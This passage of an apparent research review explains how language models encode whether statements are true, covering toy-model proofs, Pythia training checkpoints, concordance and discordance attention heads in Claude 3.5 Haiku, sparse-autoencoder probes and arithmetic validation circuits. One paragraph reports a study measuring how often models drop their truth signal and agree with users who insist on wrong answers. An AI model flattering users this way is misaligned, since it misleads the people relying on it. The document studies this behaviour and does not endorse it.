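For a subject, attention adds the correct attribute and subtracts the subject. For an attribute, it does the reverse. The two contributions from "France Paris" therefore cancel out completely, but those from "France Rome" don't:

W·e_France + W·e_Rome = −e_France + u_Paris + e_Italy − u_Rome

These four terms are at right angles, so their sum has length √4 = 2. A mismatch therefore leaves a remainder, but in different coordinates for each pair. A linear probe can't detect it before normalization, because every activation is still the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" together contain the same parts as "France Rome" and "Italy Paris". A linear probe must therefore give the two true statements the same total score as the two false ones, so it can't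 put both true statements above a cutoff and both false ones below it.

Normalization solves this problem by dividing each activation by its length. At the second token, the activation contains that token's own coordinate, a coordinate that marks the position, and half of the sum above, because attention averages over two tokens. If the position markers add nothing else, the numbers are:

| Sequence | Squared length before normalization | Position coordinate before | Position coordinate after |
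|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 | 1/√2 = 0.71 |
| France Rome | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 | 1/√3 = 0.58 |

The remainder makes the false activation longer, so dividing by the length shrinks its position coordinate more. A probe that reads only this coordinate, with a cutoff of 0.64, classifies every pair correctly.

Normalization also changes the model's confidence. After "France Paris Japan", the activation is relatively short, so dividing by its length leaves a strong prediction of "Tokyo". After "France Rome Japan", nothing has canceled the "Paris" that attention added for France, so "Paris" and "Tokyo" tie. The toy model thus hedges between two attributes, though ideally it would spread probability over all of them.

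The proof that truth is linearly readable depends on normalization, equal attention, perpendicular coordinates and a matrix with the pattern above. Ravfogel and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified version without position markers, three large training steps produce this pattern, with errors that shrink as the number of facts grows.

The pattern arises even if every training sequence is true, so in this model the truth signal can be a by-product of storing facts. But when the researchers let training adjust attention too, again with only true sequences, the model learned to attend to the current token and not to the first fact, and no truth signal appeared.

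### Facts first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained every part of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with 99% of sequences true. Within 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the model had memorized the facts and predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even when the first was false. True and false sequences abruptly became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. At about the same time, the model's predictions after a false statement became less confident. Probes at the second subject eventually reached an average AUROC of 0.91. As in the simpler model, they worked only after normalization.

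The order makes sense because a model can't detect that "Rome" is wrong before it has stored "Paris". The delay also fits how little the signal can reduce the loss. When 99.9% of sequences were true, the possible reduction fell from 0.08 bits to 0.01, and the signal took longer to appear.

The same order appeared when the researchers trained small transformers with feedforward blocks on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts. They paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. Because the researchers built co-occurrence into the data in all these experiments, the results show that it can produce a truth signal, but not that it does so in ordinary training.

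### Tests on pretrained models

Llama-3-8B behaves as the hypothesis predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower when the sentence followed two false statements instead of true ones. But a model that simply imitates the examples in its prompt would also show this drop.

An intervention links the effect more closely to a truth direction. In layer 11, the researchers added three times the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false statements. They did not report a comparison with random directions.

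To look for the two phases, they used saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training. They measured how often it completed facts correctly and how much more uncertain it was after false statements than after true ones. They also trained probes to detect whether the preceding statements were true. The table shows some of the results:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false statements | Probe AUROC |
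|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see signs of the two phases here, but the signs are weak. The extra uncertainty kept growing after memorization had slowed, but by step 3,000 it had already reached 42% of its final value, while memorization had reached only 28%. As they point out, new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training. Each fact might go through the two phases at a different time, which these averages would hide.

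They also found no evidence that normalization creates the signal in Pythia, where the signal develops gradually over many layers, so the toy model's exact mechanism probably doesn't carry over. The general idea that a model compares the stated attribute with the one it has stored may still be right. A production model has attention heads that detect mismatches between the two, as described below.

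### When different kinds of truth should share a signal

If texts that are wrong about geography also tend to be wrong about history, one variable helps to predict both kinds of error, but not if the errors are unrelated. The co-occurrence hypothesis therefore predicts a common signal for kinds of truth that occur together in the training text, and weaker sharing for those that don't.

The toy model's formula extends to this case. Suppose half of all geography statements and half of all history statements are true. If the two always agree within a text, knowing whether the geography is right reduces uncertainty about the history by 1 bit. If they agree three-quarters of the time, the reduction is 1 − H₂(0.75), or 0.19 bits. If they agree half the time, it is zero. A moderately loose connection between the topics would thus remove most of the benefit of sharing one truth signal across them.

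This prediction doesn't follow from the toy mechanism. In that mechanism, any mismatch shrinks the same position coordinate, whatever the fact is about, so it could produce a shared readout even for facts whose errors never occur together. It also doesn't cover claims that a model can't check by looking up a stored attribute, such as long sums.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained each of their English-language models on a single relation, so they haven't tested whether different relations share a signal. The transfer between kinds of truth described above is compatible with the prediction, but Ying and colleagues say that their results only "begin to address" the question. A direct test would measure how often different kinds of error occur together in a model's training text, and check whether probes transfer better between kinds that occur together more often.

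The closest thing to such a test is an earlier experiment by Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They trained small transformers on equations from four imaginary writers. Each operator, such as addition, had a true and a false meaning. In one version of the data, two writers mostly used the true meaning of every operator, and the other two mostly used the false one. In the other version, each writer was truthful about different operators. The researchers trained probes on half of the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be truthful, then tested them on the rest. The probes did better in the first version, and their results varied more in the second.

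This is the predicted pattern, but each equation began with its writer's name, so in the first version a probe could succeed just by recognizing the two truthful writers. In a more convincing follow-up, the researchers left one operator out of the training data for some writers. When the data contained a consistently truthful group, the model treated a writer who was truthful about the other three operators as truthful about the fourth. Without such a group, it treated that writer as wrong about the fourth, because the most similar writer in the data had been wrong about that operator.

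Joshi and colleagues also found a link between unrelated topics in a pretrained model. They trained Alpaca, a version of LLaMA, to give truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions, and its truthfulness on the other questions rose from 39% to 74%. Part of this gain may be specific to TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, a change within the margin of error.

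### What the toy model leaves out

In the toy world, the true attribute is the most frequent one, and errors are random. Real errors often repeat, like the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the effect of this by training models on math problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability shared between it and all the possible errors. With random errors, an 86-million-parameter model gave it 59%. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 49%. However, a narrower false rule, which changed only the first multiplication, received less probability than the correct one. These results concern the models' predictions, not their activations, but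 they suggest that next-token training does little to make a model favor the truth over a consistent and equally common misconception.

The frequency of a claim in the training text isn't the only thing that affects whether a model represents it as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true. The model's activations for the claim often came to resemble those for genuine knowledge. But claims that contradicted basic knowledge about the world, such as a false law of gravity, remained distinguishable. The toy model can't show this difference because its facts have no logical connections to one another.

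The toy model also has no word for "not", so its signal corresponds to t_P in the two-direction model, which tracks whether two things belong together, rather than t_G, which tracks whether the sentence is true. The toy model explains at most how a language model could detect that Paris belongs with France, but not how it handles negation.

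## The circuits that accept and reject a statement

Researchers have to trace a model's computation to find out which components produce a truth signal. This is hard with raw activations because their individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has developed a way to trace the computation through sparse features. In 2025 its researchers used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, and found that one set of attention heads responds when the parts of a statement match and another responds when they don't.

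### Splitting an activation into features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that is meant to undo this mixing. It rewrites the model's activation at each token as a combination of a few directions, called sparse features, from a very long list.

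*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. From an activation x, the autoencoder computes a list of feature strengths h, and from those a reconstruction x̂:

h = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·h + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or active to some positive degree. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec to minimize

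|x − x̂|² + λ·(sum of the strengths in h)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose each activation has only two numbers and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be reconstructed as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, with a penalty of 2.8λ, or as 2 times the third direction, with a penalty of 2λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favors the one with a single active feature.

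Real autoencoders are much larger. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) applied one to Gemma 3 4B that turns 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features, of which about 11 were active on an average prompt. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) uses a version that keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. In every version, the reconstruction leaves something out, which researchers call the error.

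Researchers label a feature by reading the passages where it is most active, or by having another language model read them, and the labels can be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that picked out text about Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The labels in the experiments below, such as "correct answer", are also interpretations.

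### Following features through the model

An attribution graph shows how the features active on one prompt led to the model's output. The version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Circuit Tracing* replaces the model's feedforward blocks with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a block's output from its input. The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

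(strength of s) × (effect of one unit of s on t).

If researchers hold the attention weights and normalization fixed at their values for that prompt, the edges leading into a feature add up to its total input. A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it, typically removing nine-tenths of the nodes while keeping about 80% of the influence on the output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces, for example, how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it used the state as an intermediate step.

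Such checks matter because the graph describes a substitute for the model. Ameisen and colleagues found that the best substitute for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was very confident. Adding the substitute's errors back makes the outputs match exactly on a given prompt, but the two models could still compute that output differently. The online post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this in a toy model, where the transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are a biased sample.

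These graphs also hold attention fixed, so they can show that information moved from "banana" to "yellow" but not why an attention head moved it, which is a serious limitation for the study of truth.

### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap. To decide how much weight to give each earlier position, an attention head computes a score for each pair of positions. If x_q is the activation at the current position (the query side) and x_k the activation at an earlier one (the key side), the score is

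score = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k

where W_QK is a matrix that belongs to the head. A sparse autoencoder expresses each activation as a sum of features, so x_q = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … and x_k = b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + …, plus an offset and an error on each side. Multiplying out the two sums gives

score = Σ aᵢ · bⱼ · (fᵢᵀ · W_QK · gⱼ) + terms for the offsets and errors

with one term for every pair of a query feature and a key feature. Researchers can then sort the terms by size and see which pairs made the head attend.

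Suppose that a color feature has strength 1 on the query side, a fruit feature has strength 2 on the key side, and the factor in parentheses is +1 if the color suits the fruit and −1 if it doesn't. To turn scores into attention weights, a head raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total over all positions. With a single other position, whose score is 0, the results are:

| Query feature | Key feature | Score | Attention to the fruit |
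|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Banana | +2 | 0.88 |
| Red | Banana | −2 | 0.12 |
| Yellow | Strawberry | −2 | 0.12 |
| Red | Strawberry | +2 | 0.88 |

Adding separate contributions from the color and the fruit cannot produce this pattern, which is why the one-layer toy model needed normalization. An attention score multiplies the two sides together, so it can reflect a match directly.

The decomposition explains scores, but a head's final attention to a position also depends on the scores at every other position. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which of those other positions are important. In many models the score also depends on the distance between the tokens, which features alone don't capture.

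To connect heads to the attribution graph, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and traced edges only between neighboring layers. The part of an edge that runs through a given head is

(strength of source) × (strength of target) × (v_tᵀ · O · V · v_s) × (attention weight)

where v_s and v_t are the directions of the source and target features, and the head's matrices V and O transform what it moves. This arrangement avoids some problems of the transcoder graphs. The feedforward blocks and attention heads are the model's own, and an edge can't skip over layers. But the features still come from a separately trained network, and the effects that pass through feedforward blocks are now approximations that may hold for only one prompt.

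### Yellow bananas and red ones

Kamath and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no and gave it the question "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They expected the model to recall the color of bananas and then compare it with the stated color, but they saw no clear evidence of this.

They traced each answer backward through its graph and found two parallel routes:

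| Step, from the answer backward | "Yellow" prompt | "Red" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Yes | No |
| Features promoting the answer | Correct answer | False statements about equalities |
| Features promoting those | Plausible properties of things | Discordant statements |
| Heads that supply their input from "banana" | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |

The "plausible properties" feature was active only in the first prompt, and the "discordant statements" feature only in the second. Both drew on similar features at the word "banana", many of them generic features for nouns. The difference lay in which attention heads carried the information, not in those input features.

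The feature pairs behind the attention scores explain which heads attend to "banana". Pairing yellow with banana raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while pairing red with banana did the opposite. When concordance heads attend to "banana", they transform what they read there into "plausible property", whereas discordance heads transform it into "discordant statement". Whether the model accepts the statement therefore depends more on which heads attend to "banana" than on what they read there.

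The model may still recall the color, but as one of many attributes of "banana" and not as a separate answer to compare with the stated one. The eigenvalues of the matrix W_QK, which don't depend on the prompt, are mostly positive in the concordance heads and mostly negative in the discordance heads. If W_QK only rescales a direction v by a factor c, its eigenvalue, then the score for v on both sides is vᵀ·W_QK·v = c·|v|². The head therefore attends more when the two positions share that content if c is positive, and less if c is negative. "Yellow" and "banana" could share content if earlier layers had already added "yellow" to the activation at "banana", much as Geva and colleagues found that early layers add many attributes to the subject of a sentence. The features that Kamath and colleagues labeled "banana" might include this information. Their result does rule out a single "bananas are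 yellow" step that the features would have made visible.

### Flipping the answer

The researchers then weakened one "yellow" feature and added one "red" feature on the "yellow" prompt, but only in the query-side input of the concordance and discordance heads. The concordance heads attended less from "yellow" to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No", even when the feature changes were moderate. This is the strongest evidence in the study. The rest of the model still had access to the word "yellow", so the feature changes must have affected the answer through these heads.

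In further tests, scaling the output of just one concordance or discordance head reversed the answer, and scaling several together strengthened the effect. Like other steering results, these may overstate the heads' normal influence. Removing the heads would test more directly how much the model relies on them, but it could understate that reliance. In another experiment in the same study, on how the model repeats a name it has already read, the researchers had to alter between 3% and 10% of heads to change its behavior. They suspect that when one head stops attending, a later one makes up for it. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they had to alter fewer than half as many. If heads also make up for each other when the model judges truth, it could keep answering correctly after losing heads it normally uses.

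Kamath and colleagues had to steer the concordance heads more strongly to turn "No" into "Yes" than they had to steer the discordance heads to turn "Yes" into "No". They suggest that a model must meet more conditions to accept a statement than to reject it. Several concordance heads might each check a different aspect of the statement, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it. Similarly, a person can see that 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 is false because the answer is far too large, without working out the product.

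This is plausible, but there are more mundane explanations. The model may have been more confident in its "No" about red bananas than in its "Yes" about yellow ones, or the discordance heads may simply have larger outputs to scale. Marks and Tegmark's interventions on LLaMA-13B are inconclusive. They also found it easier to make the model reject true statements than accept false ones when they used difference-of-means directions, but they found the opposite with logistic regression directions.

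### The same heads on a sum

The researchers also asked the model whether 18+5=23. It answered "Yes", but answered "No" when they replaced the 5 with a 6. The same concordance heads attended more from "23" to the second number when the sum was right, and the same discordance heads did so when it was wrong.

Here the important feature on the query side represented numbers separated by an interval of 5. It raised the concordance scores and lowered the discordance scores when paired with "5", and did the reverse when paired with "6". Again the researchers saw no clear sign that the model added the numbers and compared the total with 23. This fits work on arithmetic in open models, described below, which suggests that models use separate mechanisms to check a sum and to compute one.

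18 + 5 = 23 is true exactly when 23 − 18 = 5, so comparing the interval from 18 to 23 with the second number is a complete check of the sum. The model seems to have computed this interval rather than the total, and compared it with the stated 5.

If the finding holds more widely, the circuits that check these two kinds of statement partly overlap. The features that enter the heads are specific to the subject (a color, an interval between numbers), but the same heads match them. The heads differ in whether they accept or reject a statement. This arrangement falls between a single truth-checking circuit and a separate circuit for each subject.

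The evidence for the sharing is weaker than for the division. Kamath and colleagues report interventions for the banana question but only attention patterns and feature pairs for the sum. Steering the same heads until the model changed its answer about the sum would be a better test. With so few prompts, it's also unclear which other kinds of statement the heads would work for. Some statements, like "Napoleon died before the invention of the telephone", can't be checked by matching two words.

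### One job or several

An attention head that is active in two tasks may be doing the same thing in both or have several unrelated jobs. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found examples of each in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had linked one head to measuring the length of a line of text, but the head also connects the two parts of years such as 1776 and the parts of long words. Earlier work had linked another head to multiple-choice questions, but it appears to have one general role, copying whichever earlier item is about to become relevant. The researchers conclude that a head's behavior on ordinary text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

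The eigenvalues of the concordance and discordance heads suggest that these heads have a general role. The eigenvalues describe how a head treats similar content on any subject, and there is no obvious reason why a head with two unrelated functions would show such a consistent skew.

Luger and colleagues also studied a head that responds to mismatches between places. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and stated that all were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. The researchers traced this to the geometry of the head's inputs. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between a country and its own cities is slightly positive, averaging 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices transform them, that average falls to −0.47, while the similarity between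 a country and foreign cities is close to zero, so the head attends less to the country's own cities than to foreign ones.

This head resembles the discordance heads, though Luger and colleagues don't identify it as one. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended strongly (0.87) from the first part of "Ivory Coast" to a word that carried a Zambian feature. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08. The strong attention didn't require a false statement, only a country that didn't match the rest of the passage. The heads in the banana experiment may likewise detect whether things belong together rather than whether a statement is true, with later components using the result to judge the statement because the prompt asks for a judgment.

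The heads as described should respond to the denial "The color of a banana is not yellow" as they do to "The color of a banana is yellow", because both pair yellow with banana. Their output would correspond to t_P, the direction that tracks whether the named things belong together, rather than t_G, the general truth direction. The model would have to account for "not" elsewhere, perhaps in the steps leading to the "correct answer" features. Kamath and colleagues tested no denials, so this remains a prediction.

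### How two routes can produce one direction

Separate heads for accepting and rejecting may seem to conflict with the finding that a single direction often separates true statements from false ones. In fact they would produce such a direction. Write c for the strength of the match signal, d for the strength of the mismatch signal, and v_c and v_d for the directions in which the heads write them:

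activation = μ + c·v_c + d·v_d

Let c = 1 and d = 0 for a true statement, and c = 0 and d = 1 for a false one. The difference between the average true and false activations is then v_c − v_d. If v_c and v_d are at right angles and have length 1, true statements score +1 along this direction and false ones score −1, apart from a constant. A probe would find a single truth direction, and we couldn't tell from the probe that two sets of heads had produced it. If the same heads wrote the same two signals for statements about colors and sums, a probe trained on one kind of statement would also work on the other.

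This picture also fits the third group of statements that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested, those about invented places. A model has no stored facts to match with an invented name, so both signals might stay low. Above, a truth signal t and a familiarity signal k accounted for their results. Those signals are related to the ones here by

t = c − d and k = c + d

All three groups of statements get the same values of t and k as before. Probes therefore can't distinguish a model that has signals for truth and familiarity from one that has signals for match and mismatch, because each pair of signals can be recombined to give the other. Tracing heads can distinguish them, and in the banana experiment the results favor match and mismatch.

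Some evidence from other models suggests that attention supplies the truth signal. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* separately measures what attention and the feedforward block add to the residual stream at the layer where truth is easiest to read. In all fourteen models, a direction fitted to the attention output separated true from false statements better than one fitted to the feedforward output. In Gemma-2-2b, for example, the AUROCs were 0.895 and 0.815. In four models, the lead was below 0.03, the paper's own threshold for a real difference. Some advantage for attention is expected because the measurements come from the full stop, where only attention can bring in information about the earlier words. The results are consistent with matching heads but don't show that these models have any.

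The later steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be shared more widely than the concordance heads. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Kamath and colleagues found "correct answer" features at the right option, and moving these features to another option changed the model's choice. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), such features usually still favor the right option when the context leads the model to pick a wrong one. Kamath and colleagues could not determine how the model computed the features in the multiple-choice case, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens. The signal could come from those heads there too, or from a different circuit that writes to the same features.

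### Whether sparse features make better probes

If sparse features are the units a model uses to represent concepts, probes built from them should need less data and work better on new kinds of text. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. The tasks ranged from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether an answer to a science question was correct. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

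They tested whether these probes would help someone who already had five ordinary methods to choose from. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data, both with and without sparse probes among the options. With plentiful, balanced data, a sparse probe was picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding sparse probes slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons, sparse probes did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test text differed from the training text.

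A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. A feature can thus be narrower than its label suggests. A "correct answer" feature that works on English trivia might similarly miss correct answers in other languages or formats.

The results also depend heavily on the comparison. Sparse probes that read only the last token beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of tasks. That figure rose to 19.6% when the sparse probes could use the strongest value of each feature anywhere in the text, but fell to 8.7% when ordinary probes could draw on the whole text as well. Kantamneni and colleagues call their study a single data point, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and point out that even a model's true features might make only slightly better probes. Poor probing results also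 don't undermine the banana experiment, because its main evidence comes from changing the inputs to particular heads.

Work from 2026 that applies sparse features to truth and related properties hasn't overturned this result. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports that 100 features, out of about 131,000, detected a model's false answers better than competing methods. But this success is on a single problem, output correctness, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that wins on individual tasks didn't add up to a general advantage.

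*The Hypocrisy Gap* (Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda, 2026) builds a truth direction from sparse features. The direction was trained on neutral questions about whether a claim was correct, then used to measure how far a model's explanation dropped along it when a user insisted on a wrong answer. The size of this drop predicted whether the model would agree with the user, with AUROCs of 0.73 for Gemma-2B, 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B. The comparison method, which used the model's probabilities for the two verdicts, scored between 0.42 and 0.50. Scores below 0.5 are informative when reversed, so its 0.45 for Qwen is equivalent to 0.55, the same as the sparse direction's score. The main results include no ordinary probe, so they don't show whether sparse features helped.

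Lee used 85 prompts based on 17 philosophical puzzles to look for features that distinguish kinds of incoherence. The clearest candidate was active on only three of the 32 paradoxes and on no other prompts. The candidates for plain contradictions were active on nearly every prompt, and only the strength of their activation differed. Lee presents the candidates as leads for further study, since the same 85 prompts were used to select and display them. Lee also ran no interventions to test whether the model uses these features.

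## How a model contradicts itself without registering it

A small language model can work out that 5 + 8 is 13 and still approve a solution that uses 16 as the sum. If everything a model computed about a question fed into one truth signal, contradictions like this should be rare. There are at least three kinds of contradiction. A model may accept a statement that it would never write, or reject one that it would write. It may have learned two claims that can't both be true. Or researchers may use a probe to decode one answer from the model's activations while the model outputs another.

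A model can have two conflicting pieces of information without registering the contradiction. To register it, the model needs an internal state that depends on whether they conflict, and that state has to affect what the model does next, for example by making it reject a solution.

### Approving a sum the model would not write

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) gave four small models word problems with worked solutions. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution adds the numbers in an equation and then repeats the total in a sentence. The model has to judge whether the reasoning is valid. The researchers wrote eight differently worded templates and filled them with names, objects and numbers to make 6,000 pairs per template. Each pair had a correct solution and a copy with a wrong total, either in the equation or in the final sentence.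 A model passed a pair only if it accepted the correct version and rejected the other, so guessing would pass about 25% of pairs.

They then put the same wrong total in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples."

| Model | Pairs passed, error in equation only | Pairs passed, error in final sentence only | Pairs passed, same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
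| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 90% | 89% | 41% |

The model trained specially for mathematics was the best at finding single errors and the worst at finding repeated ones. Yet all four models gave the right total every time they had to complete the equation themselves.

### Tracing the check

The researchers looked for the connections between components that most affected the models' verdicts. The direct method is activation patching, which Marks and Tegmark used in their experiment with *uno*. Here, the researchers would copy activations one at a time from a run on a solution with an error into a run on the correct solution, to see which ones move the verdict toward "invalid". But this takes a separate run for each replacement, and the models have between 85,000 and 1.6 million connections at each token position.

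Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore used an approximation called edge attribution patching. Let P be the model's score for "invalid" minus its score for "valid", and let z be what a connection carries. The estimated effect of replacing z is

(z with the error − z without it) · ∂P/∂z

where ∂P/∂z is how fast P changes as z changes, measured on the correct solution. If a connection carries 2.0 with the error and 0.5 without it, and P rises by 0.4 for each unit, the estimate is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. One run on each solution gives every value of z, and a single backward pass through the model gives every slope.

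For each template, they ranked the connections by the size of this estimate and kept the top 100. They then added 20 at a time until the reduced model's difference in scores between the two solutions was within 1% of the full model's. That took between 100 and about 900 connections. The stopping rule partly explains the close match, so it is more informative that the connections carried over to other wording. For errors in the equation, Qwen-2.5-1.5B needed only the 245 connections that appeared in at least five of the eight templates. It also used much of the same circuit for both kinds of error. The 49 connections common to the two circuits reproduced 79% of the effect for errors in the equation and 83% for errors in the final sentence. The method assumes that effects are proportional to changes in z, so it may have missed parts of the circuit.

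Most of these connections were in the middle layers, at the total in the final sentence. They included attention heads that the researchers call consistency heads. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, one such head attended strongly from each digit of the final total to the corresponding digit in the equation if the two matched. All the totals, right or wrong, were between 10 and 19, so the first digits always matched and only the second could differ. Attention between the second digits was low when the equation had 16 and the sentence had 13, but high when both had the wrong total, 16, as it was for a correct solution. Other heads attended most to numbers that differed.

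These heads resemble the concordance and discordance heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they compare one stated total with another instead of comparing a total with the numbers being added. This comparison can catch any error that appears only once, so the high scores for single errors are not evidence that the models check the addition.

An intervention showed that the heads can control the verdict. While Qwen-2.5-1.5B read a solution with a repeated error, the researchers replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns, scaled up about threefold, from a solution whose totals disagreed. The model then rejected far more of the wrong solutions. Altering six randomly chosen heads served as a control. The other three models behaved similarly. However, the information that something was wrong came from the patterns the researchers inserted.

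### A result that arrives too late

Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that the models calculate the right total too late to use it in the check. The circuits that complete "5 + 8 =" are mostly in the higher layers, while the consistency heads are in the lower to middle ones. Linear probes trained to read the correct total from the activations in Qwen-2.5-1.5B succeeded only in the higher layers. A middle layer can't use a result that first appears in a higher layer, even if that result was calculated at an earlier token.

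Phi-3-Mini fits this explanation. It caught more of the repeated errors than any other model tested, and the correct total was partly readable in its middle layers. But Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B caught the fewest, even though one of the paper's captions reports moderate probe accuracy in its middle layers too.

The researchers tested the explanation by moving the late result to an early layer. They used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which processes numbers one digit at a time. In the equation "5 + 8 = 16", they took the activation from layer 22 at the "1" and added it to layer 1 at the "6". At the "1", the model is about to predict the next digit, so the activation should contain information about the correct digit, "3". Adding it at the "6" puts the correct digit alongside the stated one before the check takes place.

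Accuracy on repeated errors started at 12% and improved by "around 81%". The researchers say they closed the gap, which implies that they mean percentage points and that accuracy reached about 93%. Accuracy on errors in the equation alone did not fall markedly. Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini also improved substantially, from 3% and 41% respectively, but Llama-3.2-3B improved only modestly from 12%. The researchers attribute Llama's smaller gain to the simplicity of their method. It may also be because Llama reads a two-digit number as one token, so it never predicts the second digit separately.

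The model computed the added activation before it processed the wrong digit, so the activation can't have contained a ready-made error signal, and the comparison must have happened later. However, the paper describes no control that used an unrelated activation, so some of the improvement could come from adding any activation at all.

The experiment also leaves open whether the models register the error in their last few layers, where both 13 and 16 are available. Bertolazzi and colleagues probed for the correct total, not for a mismatch between it and the stated one. Poulis and colleagues' probes separated correct from incorrect one-step equations in a larger Llama model. A similar signal could exist in these small models but come too late to change the verdict.

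These findings cover single-digit addition in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters that had to give a verdict immediately. A model that writes out its own calculation first can get around the problem, because the "13" it writes enters at the first layer like any other text, and a consistency head can then compare it with the 16 in the solution.

### Two incompatible facts in memory

A model can also learn conflicting facts from different documents. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts by writing short biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had a second biography that changed only the university or employer. The researchers continued training four models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on all the biographies, and trained another copy of each model without the second biographies for comparison. They then gave the models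 prompts such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of" and followed the two possible answers through the layers.

To do this they used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities as if it were the last layer. They summarized the probabilities by their entropy:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 1 when two tokens have half each. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell similarly in both copies until layer 40. It then kept falling toward 0 in the copy without conflicts but rose toward 1 in the copy with conflicts. The remaining models showed the same pattern.

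Pham and colleagues conclude that a model forms its prediction early and that the conflicting fact appears only in the final layers. The logit lens can't quite establish this, because it detects information only in the form that the last layer uses to choose a token, and both universities might be present earlier in another form. The finding does show that the competition between them becomes visible late.

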